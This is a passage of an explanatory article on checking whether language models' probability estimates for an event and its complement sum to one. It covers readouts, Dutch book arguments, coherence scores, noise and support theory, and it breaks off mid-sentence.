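# Testing Language Models' Probabilities with Pairs of Opposite Questions

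## The test: asking for a probability and for its opposite

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People also use language models to estimate probabilities, such as how likely it is that a storm will occur, that a share price will fall, or that a document supports a claim. A simple way to test these estimates is to ask for the probability that an event will happen and, separately, for the probability that it won't.

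Suppose a user gives a model a document and a claim and asks how probable it is that the document supports the claim. The model answers 0.7. In a new session, where the model has no access to the first exchange, the user supplies the same document and claim and asks how probable it is that the document does not support the claim. The model answers 0.6. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) uses this pair of numbers to show what the usual evaluations of model probabilities can miss. Each answer looks reasonable by itself, but the two probabilities must sum to 1 and these sum to 1.3, so no single belief about the claim yields both. Whatever probability of support one settles on, at least one of the answers is off by 0.15 or more.

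### Terms

An *event* is anything that either happens or does not, including something that is already true or false, such as whether the document supports the claim. The *complement* of an event is the event that occurs exactly when the first does not. Exactly one of the two must occur, so their probabilities must sum to one, a requirement called *complementarity*. An *inverted pair* consists of a question about the probability of an event and another about the probability of its complement.

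The *signed deviation* of a pair is the sum of its two probabilities minus one. For the document and the claim, it is 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = +0.3. A positive value means the two answers together give too much probability to "yes". A model that answered 0.4 and 0.3 would have a signed deviation of −0.3. The *absolute deviation* ignores the sign and is 0.3 in both cases. An evaluator with many pairs needs the average of each, because two pairs at +0.3 and −0.3 have an average signed deviation of zero even though both fail.

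The *same-side rate* is the share of pairs in which both answers are above 0.5 or both are below it. Answers of 0.7 and 0.6 count towards it, but 0.9 and 0.4 do not, although their deviation is the same. The difference matters when software acts on the answers. If a model gives 0.7 to "the document supports the claim" and 0.6 to "the document does not support the claim", a rule that accepts every statement with a probability above 0.5 would accept both, so the outcome would depend on which question the programmer wrote. With 0.9 and 0.4, the rule would accept only the first statement, so the outcome would be the same whichever question the programmer wrote.

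The test assumes that the two questions match. A pair has *framing symmetry* if its two wordings differ only in which outcome they name, and not in tone, length, difficulty or presupposition. "Will the merger go through?" and "Will regulators manage to block the merger?" are far from symmetric. The second question is loaded, and it isn't the exact opposite of the first, since a merger can also collapse for lack of money. Li and colleagues keep their pairs as close as English allows by asking "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", where X is one of three possible classifications of a text. They avoid the more natural "Is the label not X?" because English speakers can hear it as a leading question. The added "not" can still break the symmetry. When X is a negative word such as "contradiction", the second question becomes a double negative and is probably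 harder to read.

### Three ways to get a number out of a model

An evaluator needs a *readout*, a procedure that turns a model's output into a probability, because nobody can look up the model's probability for an event in its parameters. Three readouts are common.

The *first-token readout* calculates a probability from the weights a model computes before it writes anything. The model assigns a weight to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and these weights sum to one. The evaluator asks a yes/no question, instructs the model to answer in one word, and inspects the weights. If "yes" has 0.63 and "no" has 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the evaluator divides 0.63 by 0.90 and records a probability of 0.7. Li and colleagues use the 100 highest-weighted tokens and add up the variants of each answer that differ only in spacing or capitals. Matta,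 Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show the model an answer, ask it to judge that answer "true" or "false", and divide the weight on "true" by the combined weight on both words.

A *verbalized probability* is a number the model writes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ask for a single number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. Li and colleagues ask for separate numbers for "yes" and "no" in the same reply, then rescale them to sum to one. The rescaling makes each reply internally consistent, so failures can be found only by comparing the replies to two questions. Written probabilities also tend to be coarse. Of the 960 that Li and colleagues collected from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, 70.1% were either 0.95 or 0.05.

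The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so repeated answers can differ. If 11 of 16 replies are "yes", the readout is about 0.69. Matta and colleagues use 16 samples per question and have a language model group the replies that mean the same thing, which open-ended questions require. The method assumes that the spread of a model's answers equals its uncertainty about the world, an assumption they call sampling faithfulness. But a model that puts the probability of support at 0.7 might sensibly reply "yes" all 16 times, since "yes" is the better single answer, and "no" all 16 times to the opposite question. The readouts would then be 1 and 0, which sum to 1 as they should, but both would be wrong.

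A few recent systems return a probability directly. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, takes a text and a declared question and returns a number instead of prose. Its users don't have to choose a readout, but they have the same reason to check whether the numbers are consistent with each other.

### No answer key

Most ways of grading a probability require knowing the outcome. To check a forecaster's 70% forecasts, an evaluator has to wait and count whether about 70% of the predicted events happen. To check an inverted pair, the evaluator needs only the logical relation between the two questions, which they know because they wrote them.

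*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes this test. If several questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must be related in a corresponding way, and a model whose answers violate that relation is wrong on at least one of the questions. In an inverted pair, the questions concern complementary events, so the answers must sum to one. Fluri and colleagues proposed such checks for systems that outperform people, whose individual decisions no human can mark as right or wrong, and tried them on chess programs, legal judgments and forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. If a model answers 0.7 and 0.6, the check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which.

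This makes the test usable where answers can't be graded yet. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the probabilities of single-day stock returns two, five and ten years ahead and could score the consistency of the answers immediately. The test also works where an answer key exists but people dispute it. In one item that Li and colleagues used, the question is how the second of two sentences about screening patients for substance abuse relates to the first. Of 100 human annotators, 60 judged that the second contradicts the first, 37 that it might or might not be true, and 3 that it follows. Grading against the majority label means treating 40 people as mistaken, but an evaluator who asks for the probabilities of "contradiction" and "not contradiction" doesn't have to take sides. The test is also cheap. The 3,360 calls that Li and colleagues made to Jev cost less than eight US cents altogether.

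### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it satisfies the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no probability is below zero or above one, an event that is certain to happen has probability one, and when two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Complementarity follows because exactly one of an event and its complement will happen. Coherence also covers the relations among three or more events.

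*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the events to which a model gives 0.7 occur. *Accuracy* concerns individual cases, and its simplest measure is how often the model's answer falls on the correct side of 0.5. A model can lack any one of these three properties and still have the other two.

A model could give 0.6 to every event that happens and 0.4 to every event that doesn't, and answer the opposite questions with 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. Each pair would sum to one, and the model would always be on the right side of 0.5, but it would be poorly calibrated because the events it rates at 60% would happen every time.

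A model can be coherent and calibrated without being accurate. If half the events in a set occur, a model that answers 0.5 to both questions of every pair meets the first two conditions but predicts the events no better than a coin toss. Matta and colleagues make a similar point about calibration with a model that attaches its own overall success rate to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from the numbers which answers to trust. Li and colleagues describe a version with three possible labels, in which a system answers 1/3 to every "is it X?" and 2/3 to every "is it not X?". The system would pass each of their consistency checks, but its answers would give no information about the text.

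In an invented example of a failure of coherence alone, a model answers both questions of an inverted pair in each of twenty cases.

| Cases | "Will it happen?" | "Will it not happen?" | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | happens | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | does not happen | 1.8 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.9 | happens | 1.0 |
| 12–19 | 0.1 | 0.9 | does not happen | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | does not happen | 0.2 |

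On the positive questions, the model gives a probability of 0.9 ten times, and the event happens in nine of those cases. It gives 0.1 the other ten times, and the event happens in one. The answers to the negative questions are just as good, so both columns are perfectly calibrated, and in each column 18 of the 20 answers are on the correct side of 0.5. But in case 10 the model gives 0.9 to both an event and its complement, and in case 20 it gives 0.1 to both. Calibration is an average over many cases, so it doesn't help a user who has to decide case 10.

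Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models and found that the more coherent ones were mostly also more accurate. They also point out that coherence alone is a weak requirement. A forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, for example, is perfectly coherent.

### The betting argument

The classic argument that two probabilities should be consistent with each other uses bets. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti arrived at it independently in the 1920s and 1930s, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing.

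A stated probability can be treated as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If a model gives 0.7 to "the document supports the claim" and 0.6 to "the document does not support the claim", the fair prices of the two tickets are 0.70 and 0.60. A model that buys both at these prices spends 1.30. Exactly one ticket pays, so the model gets back 1 and loses 0.30 whether or not the document supports the claim.

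A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, placed at someone's stated probabilities, that loses that person money whatever happens. With one ticket of each kind, the sure loss equals the absolute deviation. When the probabilities sum to less than one, the other party buys the tickets instead. At 0.4 and 0.3, for example, the model sells both for 0.70 and must pay out 1. Even a small mismatch can guarantee a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, both probabilities are 0.51, so the tickets cost $1.02 and the buyer is certain to lose two cents. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, called degrees of belief that permit a Dutch book incoherent, which is the origin of the technical term. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the converse, which is roughly that if probabilities obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

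Philosophers have disputed what the argument establishes. An incoherent agent can refuse to bet, or may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit the mismatch. Alan Hájek observed that the same prices also permit a sure gain if the agent is on the other side of the trades, and he proposed a reformulation in which agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. These objections challenge the claim that incoherence will cost anyone money, but they don't affect the arithmetic, which is all that the test of a language model uses. Andrews and Sarkar, who build a formal score out of such bets, say that their "profits" measure inconsistency and that nobody could earn them.

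### What a failed pair could mean

A model's "belief" here means one set of probabilities from which all its answers would follow. Whether models have such beliefs is an open question. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Matta and colleagues use coherent belief as a standard to measure models against, without assuming that models meet it. They note that a violation refutes the combined hypothesis that the model's beliefs are coherent and that the readout reports them faithfully, so either part could be false. The wording of the questions can also cause a violation, because a pair without framing symmetry can draw out conflicting answers for reasons that have little to do with probability.

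Li and colleagues found direct evidence that the readout matters. They put the same 480 inverted pairs to Qwen3.8-27B under two readouts, changing only the final instruction on how to answer. The average signed deviation was −0.264 with the first-token readout, meaning too little probability on "yes", and +0.054 with verbalized probabilities, meaning slightly too much. A single fixed set of beliefs could not produce both results if both readouts reported it faithfully. So when a model answers 0.7 and 0.6, the sum of 1.3 alone doesn't show whether the cause is a confused belief, a badly matched pair of questions, or a poor readout.

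## What the pair's sum can and cannot detect

Suppose a model answers 0.70 to "Will the bill pass this year?" and 0.45 to "Will the bill not pass this year?" The signed deviation is +0.15. Several mistakes could produce that figure, and some much larger mistakes would not affect it.

### Errors that cancel

Let P be the probability that the available evidence supports, s the model's answer to the positive question, and n its answer to the negative one. Each answer can then be split into parts:

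s = P + e + b

n = 1 − P − e + b′

The term e is the model's error about the event. A model that overestimates the bill's support in parliament has a positive e, which raises its answer to the positive question and lowers its answer to the negative one by the same amount. The terms b and b′ are errors from the wording of each question or from the answer format. Both are positive if, for example, the model has a *yes-lean*, a tendency to give too much probability to whatever statement the question contains.

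Adding the two equations removes P and e:

s + n − 1 = b + b′

So the signed deviation contains no information about how wrong the model is about the event. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.30 and the model answers 0.95 and 0.05, it passes the test perfectly because its answers sum to 1, even though it is badly wrong about the bill.

Some wording errors also cancel. If a model associates the word "bill" with failed legislation, it may lower its answer to the positive question by 0.10 and raise its answer to the negative question by the same amount. Then b is −0.10, b′ is +0.10, and the sum is still one. From the two answers, nobody could distinguish this error from an ordinary error about the event. The sum does detect a net tendency to favour or disfavour the statement in the question.

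When the test finds a deviation, the pair alone can't show which question it came from. For example, if the answers are 0.70 and 0.45, b and b′ must add up to 0.15, but infinitely many combinations of values do.

| Wording error in the 0.70 (b) | Wording error in the 0.45 (b′) | The model's estimate without wording errors (P + e) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.15 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0 | +0.15 | 0.70 |
| +0.075 | +0.075 | 0.625 |
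| +0.30 | −0.15 | 0.40 |

The last row is less natural than the others, but it is consistent with both answers, and it would put the model's estimate on the other side of one half. Knowing the outcomes of many such bills would show which set of answers is further from the truth on average, but it wouldn't separate e from b, because both shift the answer to the positive question in the same way.

### The nearest coherent pair

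An evaluator who has two conflicting answers and no reason to prefer either can combine them. The answer to the negative question implies a probability of 1 − n for the event, here 0.55, and the average of that and s is the *symmetrized estimate*:

q = (s + 1 − n) / 2

For the bill, q is (0.70 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.625. In the decomposition, q equals P + e + (b − b′)/2, so a yes-lean of equal size in both answers cancels out, but the error about the event, e, remains in full. If the whole excess of 0.15 came from one question, half of it also remains in q.

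Geometry gives another reason to choose this number. Plot each pair of answers as a point in a square, with s on the horizontal axis and n on the vertical axis. The coherent pairs are the points (q, 1 − q), which form the diagonal line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The squared distance from the model's answers to a point on this line is

(s − q)² + (n − 1 + q)²

and setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = (s + 1 − n)/2. The symmetrized estimate is thus the projection of the model's answers onto the line, the coherent pair that changes them least. Writing d for the signed deviation, the projection subtracts d/2 from each answer, so 0.70 and 0.45 become 0.625 and 0.375.

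This replacement reduces the pair's total squared error whether or not the bill passes, so it can be made without knowing the outcome. The ideal answers are (1, 0) if the bill passes and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and both points are on the diagonal line. The projection moves the model's answers to the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the original answers to either ideal point is therefore the squared distance to the line plus the squared distance along it. The projection removes the squared distance to the line, which is (d/2)² + (d/2)² = d²/2.

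| | Total squared error of 0.70 and 0.45 | Total squared error of 0.625 and 0.375 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | 0.29250 | 0.28125 | 0.01125 |
| The bill does not pass | 0.79250 | 0.78125 | 0.01125 |

The guarantee applies to the two answers together, so the correction can make one of them worse. If the bill passes, the correction has moved the answer to the positive question from 0.70 to 0.625, further from the truth, and its squared error rises from 0.090 to 0.141. The other answer's squared error falls by slightly more. A user who only asks the positive question may therefore get a less accurate answer from the correction. For someone who would otherwise choose between the two wordings by tossing a coin, the correction reduces the squared error by d²/4 on average.

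The improvement is also small, at 0.011 in this example, while the total error is 0.29 or 0.79 depending on what happens to the bill. Most of the error in a forecast like this comes from uncertainty and mistakes about the event, which the correction does not reduce.

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a much more general version of the guarantee. It applies to any *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that forecasters expect to be lowest when they announce the probability they believe. Squared error is proper. In their example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. Absolute error is not proper, because announcing 0.65 instead of 0.6 would lower the forecaster's expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

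Their theorem establishes that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and that no other set does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. It covers any finite collection of events, including events where one implies another. Properness matters even for the bill. Under absolute error, which isn't proper, the projection leaves the pair's total penalty unchanged, at 0.75 if the bill passes and 1.25 if it doesn't.

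The theorem assumes that the total penalty is the sum of a separate penalty for each answer. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) concludes that the result holds under much weaker conditions. However, the best coherent replacement depends on the scoring rule, and for rules other than squared error it generally differs from q.

### Ways to score a deviation

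The absolute deviation, |d|, is the simplest score and the easiest to interpret. Evaluators also use scores based on bets and on statistical tests, and these scores rank some pairs differently.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measuring the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit of total stake. The stake must be limited because a bettor who can make a sure profit once could otherwise multiply it without end. For the pair 0.70 and 0.45, the bettor sells the model half a ticket of each kind, receives 0.35 + 0.225 = 0.575, and pays out 0.50 whatever happens. The profit is 0.075, or |d|/2.

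No other division of the stake guarantees a larger profit. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this guaranteed profit always equals the smallest amount x for which the answers can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than x. For a pair, x is |d|/2, because the two answers must change by |d| in total and splitting the change equally keeps the larger change as small as possible.

For a single pair, this score therefore gives the same information as the absolute deviation, but it also extends to any collection of events. Andrews stresses that when the score is zero, some probability distribution fits all the answers collected, so no further test of those answers could show them to be incoherent. With one pair this is a weak test, because the axioms require only that the probabilities of two complementary events sum to one. Adding more events can raise the guaranteed profit but never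 lower it. Andrews also recommends giving the model the same role in every question of a batch, such as "you are a forecaster assessing weather probabilities", because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

Both scores give the same result for the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01), whose sums, 1.10 and 0.90, are equally far from 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes this as counterintuitive in many applications. The first pair implies a 50% or 40% chance that the event happens. The second implies an 11% or 1% chance that it does *not* happen, an elevenfold difference. For an insurer, the second disagreement could be far more serious.

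Their alternative uses a *logarithmic market maker*, an imagined dealer who always quotes a price and changes it as people trade. The model's answers are the opening prices. A trader who moves the price of a statement from x to y earns ln y − ln x if the statement is true and ln(1 − y) − ln(1 − x) if it is false. Because trading moves the price, the trader's profit is limited even without a cap on the stake.

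The trader moves the two prices to a coherent pair, p and 1 − p, since any incoherent pair would leave a further sure profit. If the event happens, the positive statement is true and the negative one false, and the total profit is

2 ln p − ln s − ln(1 − n)

If the event does not happen, the total profit is

2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − s) − ln n

Raising p increases the profit in the first case and reduces it in the other, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives

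2 ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(s / (1 − s)) + ln((1 − n) / n)

The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) is the *log-odds*, or *logit*, of p. The trader's best price is therefore the one whose log-odds are the average of the log-odds of s and of 1 − n. With A = √(s(1 − n)) and B = √((1 − s)n), the solution is p = A/(A + B), and substituting it into either profit gives the measure:

V = −2 ln(A + B)

For (0.5, 0.6), A is √0.20 = 0.4472 and B is √0.30 = 0.5477, so A + B is 0.9949 and V is 0.010. For (0.89, 0.01), A is √0.8811 = 0.9387 and B is √0.0011 = 0.0332, so A + B is 0.9718 and V is 0.057, more than five times as large. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01. They chose this threshold to match a forecaster who gives the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidential election.

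Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use distance instead of bets, scoring a set of answers by how far it is from the nearest coherent set. The score depends on the distance chosen. Squared distance gives d²/2 for a pair. A distance built from the logarithmic scoring rule gives the same V as the market maker, and they show that for small deviations V is close to d²/(4q(1 − q)), where q is the symmetrized estimate. The denominator is largest, at 1, when q is one half, and shrinks towards zero near 0 and 1, so the same deviation gives a higher score when q is extreme.

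Paleka and colleagues also use a "frequentist" measure. It compares the model with an imaginary forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and reports how often the event occurs. Such a forecaster's answers vary by chance, most of all near one half. The measure divides the absolute deviation by a term that reflects this variation:

|s + n − 1| / √(s(1 − s) + n(1 − n) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if the result exceeds 0.129, which would happen only about 1% of the time for the imaginary forecaster. The number 400 sets how strict the test is and isn't an estimate of any real model's variability.

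| Answers | Signed deviation | Guaranteed profit per unit stake | Logarithmic measure | Frequentist measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.45 | +0.15 | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

All three pairs fail both of Paleka and colleagues' thresholds. The first pair is the worst by absolute deviation, and the last is the worst by both of their measures. Of these scores, only the signed deviation shows whether the model gave too much or too little probability to "yes".

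### Random variation

Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model shouldn't be discarded just because it gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. A language model's answers can vary in the same way, and this variation alone makes a pair's sum deviate from 100%.

If a model is coherent except for independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each answer, the noise in the sum of two answers has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. If that noise is normally distributed, an evaluator would report a mean absolute deviation of 0.071 × √(2/π), or about 0.056, even though the model has no systematic fault. When the probabilities are near one half, such a model would also fail Paleka and colleagues' frequentist test on about one pair in five.

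This baseline is the *noise floor*, the absolute deviation that random variation between repeated answers would produce by itself. Testing more pairs makes the figure of 0.056 more precise but doesn't lower it, because absolute values can't cancel. Asking each question several times and adding the pair's two average answers does lower it, and 16 repetitions would reduce it to 0.014.

An evaluator can measure the noise floor by asking the same question twice and averaging the difference between the two answers. If the noise is similar for both wordings, noise alone makes an inverted pair's sum deviate from 1 by the same average amount. The floor varies between models and settings. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests of GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the answers were the same on all five attempts, so noise explains little of that model's incoherence.

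Subtracting the floor from the measured average can greatly understate a systematic deviation. Suppose the imaginary model also has a small yes-lean, which adds 0.02 to the sum of every pair. Its mean absolute deviation rises only from 0.056 to 0.059, so subtraction would give a systematic deviation of 0.003 instead of 0.02. The mean signed deviation works better here because the noise averages out. Over 400 pairs, it would be 0.02, give or take about 0.004. But leans in opposite directions on different pairs would still cancel.

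Rounding affects the sum differently from noise. Andrews and Sarkar calculate that reporting probabilities to four decimal places can create a guaranteed profit of at most 0.00005 per unit stake, which is negligible. Coarse rounding can hide a small conflict. For example, a model whose unrounded answers would be 0.62 and 0.39 passes if it rounds to the nearest 0.05, because it reports 0.60 and 0.40.

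### Answers near zero and one

A small deviation is less impressive when both answers are near the correct ends of the scale, because there is little room for a large one. For example, a model that answers 0.99 and 0.02 has an absolute deviation of only 0.01.

This is easier to see on the logit scale, which stretches the range from 0 to 1 into one without limits, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2, and 0.99 becomes about 4.6. Complementary probabilities have opposite logits, so the logits of a coherent pair sum to zero. If a yes-lean adds 0.5 to the logit of every answer, unbiased answers of 0.5 and 0.5 both become 0.622, and their sum deviates from 1 by 0.245. Unbiased answers of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.994 and 0.016, and their sum deviates by only 0.010. The same lean therefore produces an absolute deviation about 24 times smaller for the confident pair, although the logits sum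 to 1.0 in both cases.

The logarithmic measure doesn't remove this effect, giving 0.062 for the uncertain pair and 0.0025 for the confident one. Hess and Levine find that if random noise of standard deviation S affects each logit, the expected value of the measure is roughly S²p(1 − p)/2, which is greatest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

A comparison between two models can mislead because the model that gives more extreme answers may have the smaller deviation even if it leans just as much towards "yes". To avoid this, an evaluator can compare pairs with similar symmetrized estimates, or add the logits instead of the probabilities. But logits are infinite at 0 and 1, and they greatly exaggerate tiny differences near those values. For example, the answers 0.999 and 0.01, which might differ from a coherent pair only through rounding, have almost the same logit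 sum as 0.5 and 0.91.

Matta and colleagues found a similar problem in a test with two-step questions, where the probability of answering the whole question correctly should equal the product of the probabilities for the steps. When Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote down its confidence, the probability for the whole question differed from the product by only 0.060 on average. But almost all the probabilities it wrote were close to 1.0, which kept the difference small because 1.0 times 1.0 is 1.0. With estimates from repeated sampling, which covered the whole range, the average difference was 0.257.

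Extreme answers to an inverted pair hide a failure only when one is near 1 and the other is near 0. A model that answers 0.99 to both questions has a deviation of 0.98. The same written confidences did very badly when Matta and colleagues added them up across different answers to one question. The totals should have been one but were off by 5.055 on average, so the model gave mutually exclusive answers a total probability of about six.

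### A faulty belief or a faulty readout

A failed pair shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the readout doesn't report them faithfully, or both. In the decomposition, b and b′ contain both kinds of fault.

Passing the test is no more conclusive than failing it. A model might hold incoherent beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, which sum to 1.2. If the readout subtracts 0.1 from each, the reported answers are 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to 1 and pass the test.

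Matta and colleagues propose to narrow down the cause by testing the readout separately. They rephrase a question or an answer without changing its meaning and check whether the reported confidence stays the same. If a readout passes these tests and the probabilities still conflict, they attribute the conflict to the model's beliefs.

Their own results rarely meet that condition. The sampling method gave the clearest evidence of incoherence, but its estimates moved by 0.163 on average when the question was paraphrased. The written confidences hardly moved under paraphrase, but they were nearly always close to one, so their stability means little. Matta and colleagues describe the conflicts that sampling exposed as failures of the model itself, but by their own rule that conclusion isn't yet justified, because the sampling estimates aren't stable.

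Even a deviation that stays the same when the questions are paraphrased may come from the readout rather than the model's beliefs. Suppose a readout adds 0.1 to every answer, however the question is phrased. A model with perfectly coherent beliefs would then have a signed deviation of +0.2 on every pair. To detect such a constant shift, an evaluator has to change the readout and see whether the deviation changes, as Li and colleagues did when they compared first-token and verbalized answers to the same pairs.

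Hess and Levine face the same ambiguity with *probes*, small classifiers that estimate a model's belief in a statement from its internal activity. They suggest that if several probes give nearly coherent probabilities, one might say that the model has beliefs about the statements. If the probabilities conflict, either the model has no such beliefs or the probes failed to find them.

### Sums below one as withheld judgment

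So far, a sum of 0.7 has counted as the same kind of failure as a sum of 1.3, but it need not be a failure if the model's numbers express how much support it has found for each statement rather than how probable the statement is. On this reading, answers of 0.4 and 0.3 leave 0.3 unassigned because the evidence is thin.

A sum above one is incoherent whether the model's numbers are probabilities or just the highest prices at which it would buy tickets, but a sum below one is incoherent only if they are probabilities. In the betting argument, treating the numbers as probabilities means the model must sell tickets at those prices as well as buy them. A model that gives 0.4 and 0.3 is then certain to lose by selling both tickets. If it only has to buy, it pays at most 0.70 for both and receives 1. A model that gives 0.7 and 0.6 loses under either rule, because it would pay 1.30 for the same return.

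Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, base a score on the idea of withheld judgment. Their *commitment score*, c, is the sum of the two answers, and they count only the excess above one as a violation. They point out that a model can therefore avoid every violation by giving low numbers to both statements, a weakness they call *vacuous coherence*.

Mohammad and Hasan tested small open-weight models on 204 logic problems, each with a set of premises and a conclusion. They asked the models whether the premises entail the conclusion and whether they entail its negation, and read the probability of each answer from the first token of the response. They counted a model as having decided when one answer's probability was at least 0.60 and exceeded the other's by at least 0.10.

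| Model | Mean commitment score | Mean excess above one | Share of problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 0.025 | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 0.166 | 30.9% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 0.195 | 41.7% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 0.698 | 79.4% |

Qwen2.5-3B ranks best of the four models by a wide margin when only the sum's excess above one is counted, but it decided only 15 of the 204 problems. If the questions were true complements and sums below one also counted as deviations, its mean absolute deviation would be 0.935, the worst of the four.

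The two questions in a pair are not true complements, because premises can fail to entail both a conclusion and its negation. In 62 of the 204 problems, the correct label was "uncertain", so the right answer to both questions was "no". A perfect reasoner would therefore have a mean commitment score of about 0.70, not 1. Qwen2.5-3B's score of 0.115 is still far too low. It gave no decision on 93.8% of the problems whose conclusion followed from the premises, nearly the same rate as for the problems labelled "uncertain".

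Mohammad and Hasan interpret this as systematic abstention, but a general habit of answering "no" would produce the same numbers. The readout rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one within each question, so a low probability of "yes" always means a high probability of "no", and no probability is left to represent withheld judgment. To separate the two explanations, one could ask questions that even a hesitant model should easily answer "yes" to, or offer "undecided" as an answer.

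The commitment score doesn't detect every uninformative model either. A model that answers 0.5 to every question has a commitment score of 1, the same as a model that is certain and consistent, and all the other scores are zero. A model that moves all its probabilities part of the way towards 0.5, a pattern familiar from research on human judgment, also passes, because its two answers move by equal and opposite amounts. Mohammad and Hasan's count of decided problems does detect the constant answer, since 0.5 is below their threshold of 0.60.

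## Judgment tasks given to people and to models

Psychologists were adding up people's probabilities for an event and its opposite long before language models could answer such questions. Researchers now give models many of the same tasks. Theories developed from the human results explain how probabilities can be badly distorted and still sum to one.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an influential account of these sums in *Support Theory* (1994). Standard probability theory assigns a probability to an event. Support theory assigns it to a description of the event, called a hypothesis, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities. A person who judges hypothesis A against an alternative B considers how strongly the evidence seems to favour each. If s(A) and s(B) stand for these amounts of *support*, the judged probability of A is

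P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If support is 6 for A and 4 for B, the person gives A a probability of 0.6. When the same person judges B against A, the formula uses the same two amounts and gives B a probability of 0.4. The two probabilities sum to one whatever the amounts are.

When people judge three or more possibilities one at a time, their probabilities tend to add up to more than one. Suppose three candidates apply for a job and each has a support of 10. To judge candidate A's chances, a person compares "A gets the job" with "someone else gets the job". If the person thought of every argument for B and C, "someone else" would have a support of 20 and A's probability would be one third. But people think of fewer arguments when a description is vague, so the support for "someone else" may be only 14. A's probability is then 10/24, or about 0.42, and so are B's and C's when the person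 judges them in turn. The total is 1.25. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, call the combined alternative the "residual" and attribute the excess to the support that alternatives lose when people group them together.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments agreed with both predictions. Judged probability rose when they unpacked a hypothesis into its components, and fell when they unpacked the alternative. The sum of the judgments also exceeded one by more when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

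Support theory predicts a sum of one only if both questions bring the same two descriptions to mind. "Will A get the job?" and "Will A not get the job?" probably do. But if the second question is instead "Will B or C get the job?", both rivals are named and receive their full support of 20, for a probability of 20/30. The answers are then 0.42 and 0.67, which sum to 1.08 even though the two events are complements. This failure of framing symmetry would occur even in someone who weighs the evidence for each description consistently.

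### What people's answers add up to

Several experiments from the 1990s found that people's probabilities for an event and its complement sum to about one, at least when the negation is explicit and the task is easy to understand. This may be partly due to how the question is asked. *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* argues that asking for a number makes people divide a 100-point scale between two hypotheses, which draws their attention to the alternative and makes them more likely to weigh the evidence for each side equally. Probabilities that sum to one therefore don't show that people's feelings of certainty are also complementary.

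Li and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared readouts. Qwen3.8-27B's sums were closer to one on average for written probabilities, though the cause may not be the same as in people.

Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence that people's probability judgments violate complementarity, in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*. Just before the 2020 US presidential election, they recruited 1,451 people online and kept the answers of 1,162 after checks for attention and completeness. Each participant used a slider from 0% to 100% to make 78 judgments about which candidate would win in three states. One group judged Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and another judged Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The questions covered single results ("Biden wins Ohio"), *conjunctions* (one result and another), *disjunctions* (one result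 or another) and conditional probabilities.

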